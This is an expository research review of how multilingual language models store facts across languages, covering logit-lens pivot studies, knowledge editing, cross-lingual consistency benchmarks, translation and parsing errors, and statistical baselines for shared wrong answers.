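Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They asked the models to translate single words into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill in a missing one. When a model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, for example, "flower" was more probable than 花 in the middle layers, and 花 overtook it in the last layers.

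In the translation and missing-word tasks, neither English nor Chinese stood out in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70. Wendler and colleagues measured how much of the activity pointed in directions that affect the choice of the next word, and found that this share stayed low throughout the English phase. Most of the activity therefore represented something other than English words, so they rejected the simple reading that the model works in English and then translates.

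They propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the training data contained so much English. "Flower" would then be the nearest label for a concept that the model has not yet turned into a word. The evidence fits this account better than it fits a literal translation step.

Schut and colleagues argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on the widest range of languages. English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, they rarely appeared for grammatical words such as articles and prepositions.

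Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their internal activity. For example, adding the activity for "love" minus the activity for "hate" can make a text more loving. For non-English text, vectors computed from English worked better than vectors computed from the text's own language. Schut and colleagues see this as evidence that the models select content words in an English-centered space. But the models may represent the topics more cleanly in English, their best language, which would make English vectors work better even in a shared space that isn't centered on English.

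Another of their experiments fits shared storage fairly well. When they blended the internal activity for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, the models could generally still give the right answer. Only the language of the reply changed, and it tended to be English. This suggests that a fact and its language are partly separable inside the model. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes a similar result from other researchers, who copied activity from one prompt into another and could change the concept and the language independently.

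*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the pivot evidence. It compares three methods applied to the same internal activity in a range of models. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, favored the languages of the task, as did a method that doesn't use words and instead identifies the language whose typical activity a given state most resembles.

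Each of these tools can distort the results. The logit lens can detect only what resembles output words, and it becomes unreliable in early layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may erase the detour that researchers are looking for, which is why Wendler and colleagues decided not to use it. The third method may pick up differences in script or tokenization. Still, Bayazit and colleagues found differences between models, not just between tools. In translation, English was a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in Aya 23 or Apertus, which are more multilingual.

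Other languages can also influence how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that models trained on English and a second language arrange English concepts differently from models trained only on English. For example, the representation of "wedding dress" can shift towards red or white depending on the second language. This finding, together with the shared features in the model that saw no English, makes it unlikely that multilingual models generally translate everything into ordinary English. Their middle layers probably hold a mixture that leans towards whichever language dominated training. A behavioral test that detects an English influence would not show whether it comes from such a mixture or from the model translating everything into English.

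### Model size and language-specific processing

Anthropic reported that Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, seem to have found the opposite in open models. They tested Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) on multiple-choice questions covering reading, general knowledge and common sense.

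At every fourth layer they used the logit lens to compare two versions of the answer choices:

log ratio = log (probability of the choices in the question's language ÷ probability of the choices in English)

A ratio above zero means the layer is closer to the question's language, and a ratio below zero means it is closer to English. The ratio was below zero in the middle layers of the smaller models. In Gemma 27B, it rose above zero from layer 22 onwards, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

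Languages with higher ratios tended to have lower transfer scores, as expected if leaving the shared space makes knowledge harder to reach. On some tests, but not others, this link was weaker in larger models. In Qwen, the correlation for reading comprehension went from −0.5 in the smallest model to 0.0 in the largest, while for common-sense questions it was −0.9 in both. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models can store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. If so, a large model's answers could still agree across languages while relying less on shared representations.

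They also tried to move the models' internal activity back towards the shared space by adding the average difference between activity for English questions and for the same questions in another language. In Gemma 2B this improved accuracy and consistency with English. Larger models benefited less, and in Qwen 32B, on two of the three tests, consistency with English could rise while accuracy fell. Someone who saw only the increased agreement might have concluded that the model was sharing knowledge across languages better.

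Lim and colleagues measured something different from Anthropic, so both findings can be true. They used closeness to English words in their ratio as a sign of the shared space, but a larger model could move away from English and still use language-independent features. Bayazit and colleagues also showed that the logit lens makes models look more English than other methods do. The drift in the larger models may be partly because their English bias weakens.

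Lim and colleagues also provide evidence that does not depend on English words. They reduced the models' activity for 50 parallel questions to two dimensions and plotted it. In Gemma 9B, most languages were grouped together from layer 18 to layer 38. In Gemma 27B, they were only partly aligned, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters. This suggests more language-specific processing in the larger model, although a two-dimensional plot can miss much of the structure that languages share in the other dimensions.

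Karne's experiment with Serbian suggests the opposite. Overlap between the two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million weights, to 0.65 in the largest, with 27 billion, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The difference, which is the part attributable to meaning, therefore grew from about 0.08 to 0.44, much more than the raw overlap between scripts did. Karne used dictionaries of the same size for all the models, which avoids one weakness of Anthropic's comparison, but the larger models may simply be better at Serbian.

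A large model could well have more language-independent features in its middle layers and more language-specific processing after them. Anthropic's overlap scores also peaked in Haiku's middle layers and were low in its last layers. The open-model results do not refute Anthropic's claim about scale, but they show that whether larger models share more depends on the layer, the measure, and whether the question is about concepts or the processing that leads to an answer.

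### Inferring internal representations from answers

In open models, agreement between answers is a poor guide to whether the model uses shared internal records. BLOOM's answers were 36% consistent between scripts, but edits spread between scripts only 8.4% of the time. If editing detected every shared record, and the edited facts were typical, less than a quarter of that agreement could come from shared records. Editing misses some shared records, so the true figure may be higher, but it can't be worked out from the answers alone.

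Disagreement between a model's answers in different languages is no more reliable as evidence that it lacks shared concepts. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, gave models English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in another language. They compared the models' predictions and internal activity with those for the original sentences. In the larger of two Llama 3 models, consistency recovered from the middle layers onwards but met a bottleneck in the last layer. Larger models were generally only slightly more consistent. Ai and colleagues conclude that similar representations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

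Editing is more informative because the false answer was never in the training text in any language, so the model cannot already have a second copy of it. Researchers can apply the same principle to closed models by asking about facts documented in only one language or by teaching the models invented facts through fine-tuning.

The numbers from open models may not apply to much larger ones. Ifergan and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion weights that, on average, gave correct answers for fewer than one in eight of the facts in a given language. A model with poor Hebrew may fail to use a shared record of a fact that a better model would retrieve easily. On the other hand, if Lim and colleagues are right, a larger model has more room for separate copies. Edits could therefore spread more or less widely in a much larger model than in BLOOM.

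The training mixture also matters. Llama 2 was trained on almost 700 times as much English as Chinese, and the models with a more even mixture leaned less towards English, so this lean may not carry over to other models. But if matching answers can mislead researchers about a model whose internals they can inspect, they can also mislead them about a closed model.

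## Correct answers to the same question in different languages

The simplest test that an API allows is to ask a model for the same fact in two languages and check both answers. Outsiders can do this with GPT-4o or Gemini, though they cannot overwrite a fact inside either model. Two benchmarks, MultiLoKo and SWORD, show how the test works and how easily its results can mislead.

### MultiLoKo: local questions in 31 languages

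Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, wanted questions that matter to speakers of a particular language. For each of 31 languages, they sampled paragraphs from popular Wikipedia pages and discarded topics that were too well known elsewhere. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions with short answers, for example about a local radio station. Human translators put the non-English questions into English, so that a model could answer each one in both languages. The score is:

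consistency = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ questions answered correctly in at least one

This is the overlap formula that Anthropic used for features, applied to questions. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 3% | 8% |

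Even the best models answered fewer than half of these questions correctly in both languages. The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about treating this as evidence against shared storage. The chat version of Qwen is the same model with further training, which is unlikely to have destroyed most of its shared knowledge. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute chat models' low scores partly to refusals and answers in the wrong format, both of which the formula counts as not knowing the answer.

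Their more informative result is that most models did better when the question was in the language of the place it concerned, by 6.1 points for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o, although the models are generally stronger in English. If they could recall every fact equally well in any language, they should have done at least as well in English. This is some evidence that part of their knowledge is tied to one language. The difference between the two gains does not show which model shares more across languages, because one developer's English training text may have covered more of the local topics.

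### SWORD: rejecting false statements

A model that knows a fact should also reject false versions of it. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, each with a subject, a property and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. They made four false versions of each fact by replacing the subject or the object with either a random entry or a more plausible one that appears in Wikidata with the same property. For example, a random replacement for Ottawa could be a violin, and a plausible one could be Lima.

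Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the true and false versions into 20,000 sentences in eight languages, and five models judged whether each sentence was true. The table averages the four kinds of false statement:

| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| | Korean | 67.2% | 84.5% |
| | Japanese | 70.4% | 80.6% |
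| Qwen3 8B | English | 60.8% | 84.2% |
| | Korean | 40.1% | 90.0% |
| | Japanese | 41.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | English | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| | Korean | 21.6% | 77.3% |
| | Japanese | 24.5% | 77.4% |

Gemini's results differ little between languages, which Park and colleagues take as a sign of stable factual reasoning. But Gemini also wrote the sentences, which probably helped it. The researchers kept only facts whose parts have names in all eight languages. Such facts probably appear in training text in all eight, so a model that stored each fact separately for each language could do just as well.

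The larger Qwen3 model seems better at rejecting false statements in Korean than in English, but much of this apparent success comes from a tendency to answer "false", as it also failed to accept 78.4% of the true Korean statements. Llama 3.1 8B tended to answer "true" in Korean. It accepted 88.4% of the true statements but rejected fewer than 30% of the false ones, so it would have scored higher in Korean than in English on a test with only true statements.

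Even when a model correctly rejects a false statement, it may not be recalling the fact. In 59 of 80 comparisons, models rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as random ones, although random ones should be easier to reject. Park and colleagues suspect the models rely on how familiar a combination of names is.

A correction for chance can remove the effect of a preferred answer:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

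Suppose a model answers "false" 80% of the time in each of two languages, regardless of the statement. Its answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time by chance, so a score that corrects for chance agreement is 0. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) adapts one such score, Fleiss's kappa, because simple matching gives 100% to a model that always picks the same option.

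### Why more accurate models look more consistent

Agreement rises with accuracy even if a model shares nothing between languages, and the MultiLoKo measure does not remove this effect. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p in each of two languages, and success in one language is independent of success in the other. Then:

correct in both = p²

correct in at least one = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

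consistency = p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

If the model is 90% accurate in each language, it scores 0.81 ÷ 0.99, or 82%. If it is 50% accurate, it scores 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash's average accuracy of 34% on MultiLoKo, the formula gives a consistency of about 20%, less than half of the actual 46%. A score above the formula's prediction is not enough to show shared knowledge, because some questions are harder than others, and this alone raises consistency. For example, a model could have a separate copy of each fact for each language and answer half of the questions, about famous topics, with 90% accuracy in either language, and the other half, about obscure topics, with 10% accuracy. Its average accuracy would be 50%, but its consistency would be 0.41 ÷ 0.59, or 69%, about twice what the formula predicts.

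Recent models show the same link between accuracy and apparent transfer. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4, on facts, school mathematics and a mixture of knowledge and reasoning. On all three tests, accuracy in the source language explained more than 94% of the variation in accuracy in the target languages (R² > 0.94).

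On the test of facts, the transfer score rose from 53.5% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B to 61% for the larger GPT-OSS 120B. To check whether transfer had improved, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times per language and compared questions that were equally hard for both models in the source language. On these questions, both models had an adjusted score of about 0.82 in the target languages. The larger model had more factual knowledge, but it was no better at transferring that knowledge to other languages.

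Newer models had clearly higher adjusted scores than older ones in mathematics and reasoning, but there was no such trend for facts. Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics and reasoning scores may partly reflect test questions that leaked into training text.

*MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, finds that more accurate models tend to be more consistent across languages, so differences in raw consistency scores partly reflect differences in accuracy. It also reports that GPT-4o was more accurate than two Gemma models on two difficult tests but less consistent, so accuracy does not explain every difference in consistency between models.

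### Comparing answers with the same correctness

Consistency can also improve by more than accuracy explains. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain from prompting models to work through questions in other languages. One way to separate changes in consistency from changes in accuracy is to group pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and measure agreement within each group.

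Suppose two models both give matching answers to 20% of the questions they get wrong in both languages. One is 50% accurate in each language and the other 90%, again with independent errors. Their overall agreement is:

50% accurate: 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 30%

90% accurate: 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 81%

The second model seems far more consistent, but within the group of wrong answers, both agree 20% of the time.

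If a question has only one right answer, two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one. Only pairs of wrong answers can then reveal a difference between models. The questions that a stronger model gets wrong are usually harder, so it is fairer to compare two models on questions that both got wrong in both languages.

### RankC and the need for probabilities

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to make consistency independent of accuracy by looking beyond the model's first choice. Their measure, RankC, starts from a list of candidates. For "Steve Jobs worked for", these include Apple, Nintendo, Google and Germany. The model's probabilities give a ranking of the N candidates in each language, and RankC compares the two rankings:

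P@j = number of candidates in the top j of both rankings ÷ j

RankC for one question = Σ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) ÷ Σ e^(N−k)

Both sums run over all N places. The weights favor the top of the ranking. With ten candidates, the first place counts for 63% of the score, the second for 23% and the third for 9%. The score is 0.88 if the rankings differ only in the order of the second and third candidates, and 0.37 if they differ only in the order of the first two.

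RankC can detect similarities that a count of correct answers would miss, such as when the model ranks the same wrong company first in two languages. But it still partly depends on accuracy, because when the model answers correctly in both languages, the same candidate is in the most heavily weighted place. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, so the 25% average that Qi and colleagues found for BLOOM's 3-billion-parameter version is quite close to chance. From the smallest BLOOM model they tested to this one, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose by only about 2 points.

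von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, found that further training can also change the two separately. When they trained the open model OLMo 2 7B on correct answers, its accuracy on their test rose by about 4 points and its RankC score fell by 0.6. Another training method raised RankC by 5.9 points and accuracy by only 1 to 2.

Computing RankC requires a probability for every candidate, including those the model would almost never write. Many APIs return only the text of the answer or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so RankC is mainly useful for open models.

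### Translation and answer parsing

A bad translation can change the question. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) checked a popular set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. In one problem, "every second glass" was cheaper in English, but "each additional glass" was cheaper in German. The usual program for extracting answers also misread some numbers, such as by reading the French 2.000, which means two thousand, as two.

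With the original questions and program, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. A better program raised the same model's French score to 90.0%, and corrected questions raised it to 98.4%, leaving a gap to English of 1.2 points. MultiLoKo's measure of consistency would have been at most 82% (80.0 ÷ 97.6) with the original scores and at least 98% with the corrected ones.

Bengali was an even more extreme case. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not recognize. After Peter and colleagues corrected the program and the questions, the model's accuracy in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%.

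Factual tests have the same problems. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program could not parse its answers, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of their analysis of transfer. Each model they tested also had an average score 2% to 34% lower with machine translations than with human translations.

### Names that the model cannot match

A model may recall a fact in one language but not in another because it fails to recognize the name in the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on recalling 2,619 facts in 17 languages and, separately, on translating the names in those facts. Models answered more consistently across languages when they could translate the names between those languages well. When a model could not translate either of the two names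 in a fact in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

They then added the English name to the question, for example by writing "France" in brackets after its Japanese name. The consistency of OLMo 2 13B, which learned mainly from English, rose from 0.39 to 0.55. Part of this increase is due to higher accuracy, which rose from 0.43 to 0.56. If answers in different languages were independent, the higher accuracy alone would raise consistency from about 0.27 to 0.39. But the English name does not contain the answer, so the model must have had many of these facts and failed to retrieve them from the foreign name, which caused some of its inconsistency.

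The improvement was smaller in models with more multilingual training. Gemma 3 12B improved from 0.78 to 0.83. The result is consistent with models using English as a pivot, but also with a shared record that is easiest to retrieve by its English name.

### Test questions in the training text

A model can also give the same answer in different languages because it has seen the test questions in training. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They then counted how often each model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Gemma 3 1B did so 27.4% of the time without training on the Arabic questions and 85.1% of the time after training on all of them. Random guessing would give about 6%.

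Gemma's accuracy in English rose only from 22.0% to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its matching answers must therefore have been wrong, and the model may have become more likely to choose certain options instead of memorizing the questions. The models trained on more Arabic questions also received more training overall, so either exposure to the test or the extra training could be the cause.

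Mistral 7B's accuracy in English rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, while agreement rose only from 23.9% to 30.5%. The higher accuracy may be real transfer from Arabic, but an outsider who did not know about the Arabic questions would mistake it for general knowledge. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping questions secret. Hupkes and Bogoychev do this with half of MultiLoKo, although the results in their paper come from the public half.

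### Questions with more than one right answer

A model should sometimes answer the same question differently in different languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis. American doctors estimate the risk of fractures with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses a tool with dozens more. A model that recommends one tool in English and the other in German may know both guidelines well, but a consistency test would count the different answers as a failure.

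Experts disagree about how a model should answer when the correct answer depends on the country and the question doesn't name one. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists preferred answers adapted to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues did not measure how much such questions lower consistency scores. Researchers can mostly avoid the problem by naming the country in the question or by asking about facts that are the same in every country.

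### What agreement says about shared features

High agreement between languages on well-known facts is weak evidence for shared features, because editing experiments by Ifergan and colleagues suggest that separate copies of a fact in different languages can also produce it. Agreement on obscure facts is stronger evidence, but it supports shared facts more directly than shared features.

Low agreement on factual questions is more informative. If researchers have ruled out faulty translations, parsing errors and random variation between attempts, it suggests that a model cannot use its knowledge equally well in both languages. Adding the English name to the question can then help distinguish a fact the model has not learned from one it has learned but cannot retrieve.

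Low agreement is much weaker evidence about features, because a model can share concepts without sharing the facts that connect them. GPT-4o's 45% on MultiLoKo would be equally unsurprising in a model that shares concepts but not facts and in one with few shared features.

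## The same wrong answer in different languages

If a model gives the same correct answer in two languages, it may have learned that answer separately in each. A shared wrong answer seems harder to explain this way, so it is stronger evidence of a common source. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) argue in *From Form(s) to Meaning* that separate learning would require the training text to contain the same error in both languages. Their example is a model that gives Marrakesh, rather than Rabat, as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

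The argument suits closed models, since it requires nothing but answers, and looking only at mistakes limits the effect of accuracy.

### GPT-3.5 and its own translations

Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which newer models have since surpassed. They asked it questions in English, had it translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and then asked the translated questions. They also had it reword the questions in English. They used the model's own translations in the hope that a question and its translation would mean the same thing to the model. When they used existing reference translations instead, consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points, so the model's translations were probably not the main cause of its inconsistency.

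Some questions were about simple facts, such as Olympic medalists, writers' birth years and the cities where companies are headquartered. The rest came from four benchmarks. In PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In XNLI, it judges whether one statement follows from another, and in COPA, it picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. Belebele tests reading comprehension.

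On average, the model was more consistent when its English answer was correct than when it was wrong, for both the facts and the benchmarks. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that it had learned some of its correct answers separately. PAWS and COPA offer only two options, so the size of the gap follows from the published accuracy and consistency:

correct in both = (consistency + accuracy in English + accuracy in German − 1) ÷ 2

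On COPA, the model was 84.4% accurate in English and 85.6% in German, and its answers matched on 88.8% of the questions. It was therefore correct in both languages on 79.4% of them and wrong in both on 9.4%. It repeated 94% of its correct English answers in German (79.4 ÷ 84.4) and 60% of its wrong ones (9.4 ÷ 15.6). The same calculation for the other versions gives these rates of repetition:

| Second version of the question | PAWS, correct in English | PAWS, wrong in English | COPA, correct in English | COPA, wrong in English |
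|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (average of four languages) | 79% | 70% | 94% | 55% |
| Rewording in English | 79% | 68% | 90% | 60% |

The gap is about as large when the question is reworded in English instead of translated, so it doesn't show that the model learned its correct answers separately in each language. The model may be less sure of its wrong answers, so that any change of wording can lead it to give a different one. Factual questions follow the same pattern. Across the five sets in the consistency analysis, answers matched 79% of the time after rewording in English and 80% after translation into German.

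The model averaged 86% accuracy on COPA in the other four languages, so if its errors were independent, it would repeat only 14% of its English errors. The actual rate of 55% is much higher. But each COPA question has only two options, so any two errors on the same question are the same error. The 55% rate therefore shows that the model tended to miss the same questions in each language, which could happen without any shared record.

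Questions with three possible answers, like those in XNLI, allow a slightly better test. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) tested an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on XNLI. The model repeated 77% of its correct English answers in German and 66% of its wrong ones. When asked the same questions twice in English, it repeated 99% of its correct answers and 96% of its wrong ones, so its errors were not random guesses. Combined with its accuracy, these figures imply that when it was wrong in both English and German, it chose the same wrong answer about 80% of the time. Choosing evenly between the two wrong answers would give 50%, but a model that overuses one label, such as "neutral", would also score well above 50%.

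Wrong answers are less likely to match by chance when there are no options to choose from. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 named the right headquarters city for 78.2% of companies in English and 75.4% in German, and the two answers matched for 89.4%. It was correct in both languages for at most 75.4% of the companies, so it gave the same wrong city in both languages for at least 14.0%, which is at least 64% of its English errors.

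The same wrong city in several languages is weaker evidence for a shared record than it looks, because the nearest big city is a natural guess in any language. For a company based in Issaquah, near Seattle, the model's answer was correct in English but was Seattle in German, Italian and Dutch. It was also Seattle when the English question was reworded. An outdated entry in the answer key would also produce matching "errors", since the model would give the company's new location in every language and be marked wrong each time.

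### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies have no internal record in common, so their shared mistakes indicate how often errors coincide for other reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a comparison of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

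If a closed model gave the same wrong option in French and Chinese 60% of the time, it would therefore agree with itself no more than two different models often agree with each other. The 60% figure for different models may be somewhat inflated, because not all of these models are independent. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company. A model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

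Common misconceptions are one likely cause of the same wrong answer appearing in different languages. Many people may think Marrakesh is the capital of Morocco, and they can write this in either English or German. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026), four models from different companies answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on the same 172 questions. About 44% of these concerned whether a script was used for religion, and in most of the 172, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacked it. Fukui attributes the shared errors to text that the models have in common. That is plausible, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would have much the same effect.

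A model can also prefer a wrong option without having a misconception about the subject. For *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they referred to, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the three options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Strong preferences remained even when Bradley removed the question and asked the model to pick from the options alone. If such a preference survives translation, a model will make the same mistake in several languages without having stored anything false about the subject.

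Faulty answer keys are another reason a model can appear to give the same wrong answer in different languages. Bradley also examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Translators normally carry such faults into every language, so a model can choose a correct option each time and still be marked wrong.

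Faults introduced by translation are more likely to make answers diverge. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a medical question about a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts. In the French version, the patient is female. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among questions that most strong models failed. The same check could find faulty answer keys, but researchers would have to read the flagged questions to tell faulty keys from genuine misconceptions.

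Shared errors are also consistent with an English pivot, because both answers would still come from one record. But a pivot can add errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that misread "two letters to each of them" as two letters in total when it reasoned in English about a question in another language, but not when it reasoned in the original language. This mistake occurred in the model's written reasoning. A similar mistake during internal conversion to English would cause an error in the other language that doesn't occur in English, which would reduce the number of shared errors.

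An error that occurs in French and Chinese but not in English would be harder to explain by an English pivot. Researchers would have to check several English wordings, because the Seattle error also seemed to be absent in English until the reworded question produced it.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses 40 four-option questions in both English and Korean, and picks the same wrong option on 24 of them, or 60%. To judge this figure, researchers need to know how often the wrong answers would match if the model chose them independently in each language. If qₖ is the probability of choosing wrong option k, and is the same in both languages, then:

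expected agreement = Σ qₖ²

even split: 3 × (1/3)² = 33%

70/20/10 split: 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%

If errors are split evenly among the wrong options, the model seems to give the same wrong answer in both languages 27 percentage points more often than chance predicts. If one wrong option on each question attracts 70% of the errors, the excess shrinks to 6 points, or about two questions out of 40. The standard error is about 8 points, so this could easily be luck. For 6 points to be twice the standard error, the model would have to miss about 280 questions in both languages.

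The right split for each question is hard to find. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a permutation test to compare GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions from the GPQA benchmark. The test keeps the number of times each model wrongly chose A, B, C or D, but reassigns these letters at random among the questions that both models missed. Repeating this many times shows how often the letters match by chance. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce at least as many matches as the models did.

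| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Missed by both | Same wrong option | Expected | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The test corrects for a preference for certain answer letters. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version still chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was labeled D.

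The permutation test doesn't correct for attractive options. If the tempting answer is A in one question and C in the next, reassigning the letters breaks the link between each question and its tempting answer, and the expected agreement falls to roughly a third. The excess agreement in the table can therefore come from attractive options, common misconceptions or faulty answer keys. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, including one where every model chose D although the keyed answer is B. The same test on one model's answers in two languages would have the same problem.

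### Comparing a model with itself and with others

The wrong answers of other models offer a better baseline. Researchers can compare how often one model makes the same mistake in two languages with how often different models make the same mistake in one language. Misconceptions, attractive options and faulty answer keys raise both rates, so if the first rate is higher, the difference needs some further explanation. The comparison is also fairly strict, because differences introduced by translation can lower only the first rate.

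Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, made a comparison of this kind with eight open Gemma and Qwen models. They used 13,844 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 languages. Their measure applies the usual correction for chance, with an expected agreement that depends on accuracy:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (C − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two sets of answers give to the correct option, and C is the number of options. The formula treats wrong answers as evenly spread across the incorrect options, so on its own it has the same flaw as the 33% baseline. The comparison with other models largely compensates for this.

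For all eight models, a model's answers in one language tended to match its own answers in other languages more than they matched other models' answers in the same language. The result held when Mishra and colleagues compared each model only with the one closest in size from the other family. In the two Qwen models they examined internally, pairs of languages with more similar answers also tended to have more similar internal representations.

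This is better evidence of something shared within a model than a raw count of matching errors, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The measure includes correct answers, so if a model had learned more biology than other models, separately in each language, its answers would match across languages more than they matched the other models' answers. A model's tendency to pick certain answer letters would also carry over from one language to the next.

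Agreement across languages rose with model size and accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agree more with other models when both are wrong. The rise would therefore support Anthropic's claim that larger models share more across languages only if the gap between a model's agreement with itself across languages and its agreement with other models also grew.

A stricter version would count only questions that a model missed in both languages, shuffle the answer options or leave them out, check the answer key, and use comparison models of similar accuracy. It should also include rewordings in one language, because these often changed GPT-3.5's answers. Suppose a model repeats 65% of its errors when the question is reworded in English and 60% when it is translated into Korean, while different models share 54% of their errors. The agreement specific to the model would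 then be 11 points after rewording and 6 after translation. If it were only 1 point after translation, the mistakes specific to the model would seem to be tied to English.

Even if a model clearly repeats an unusual error in two languages, machine-translated text could have introduced the error into the training data in both. Errors with a known origin would be easier to interpret. If a false year of birth appears only on German pages and a model repeats it in Korean, the cause is unlikely to be a common misconception or an attractive answer option. Outsiders can search the web for such errors, but they can't be sure what was in the training data. They can be surer if they fine-tune the model on a false fact themselves.

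Nobody appears to have published the full comparison for a closed model. Ohmer and colleagues tested a closed model in several languages but had no other models for comparison, while Ding compared closed models in only one language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares several models in several languages, but its questions are about how to vote on Swiss proposals and have no correct answers. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the proposals, and Claude did so on 93.8%. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time, so independent votes would agree in all four languages only about 13% of the time. Something clearly carries over between languages, but it could be a general political leaning that the model applies to each proposal, rather than a stored answer for each one.

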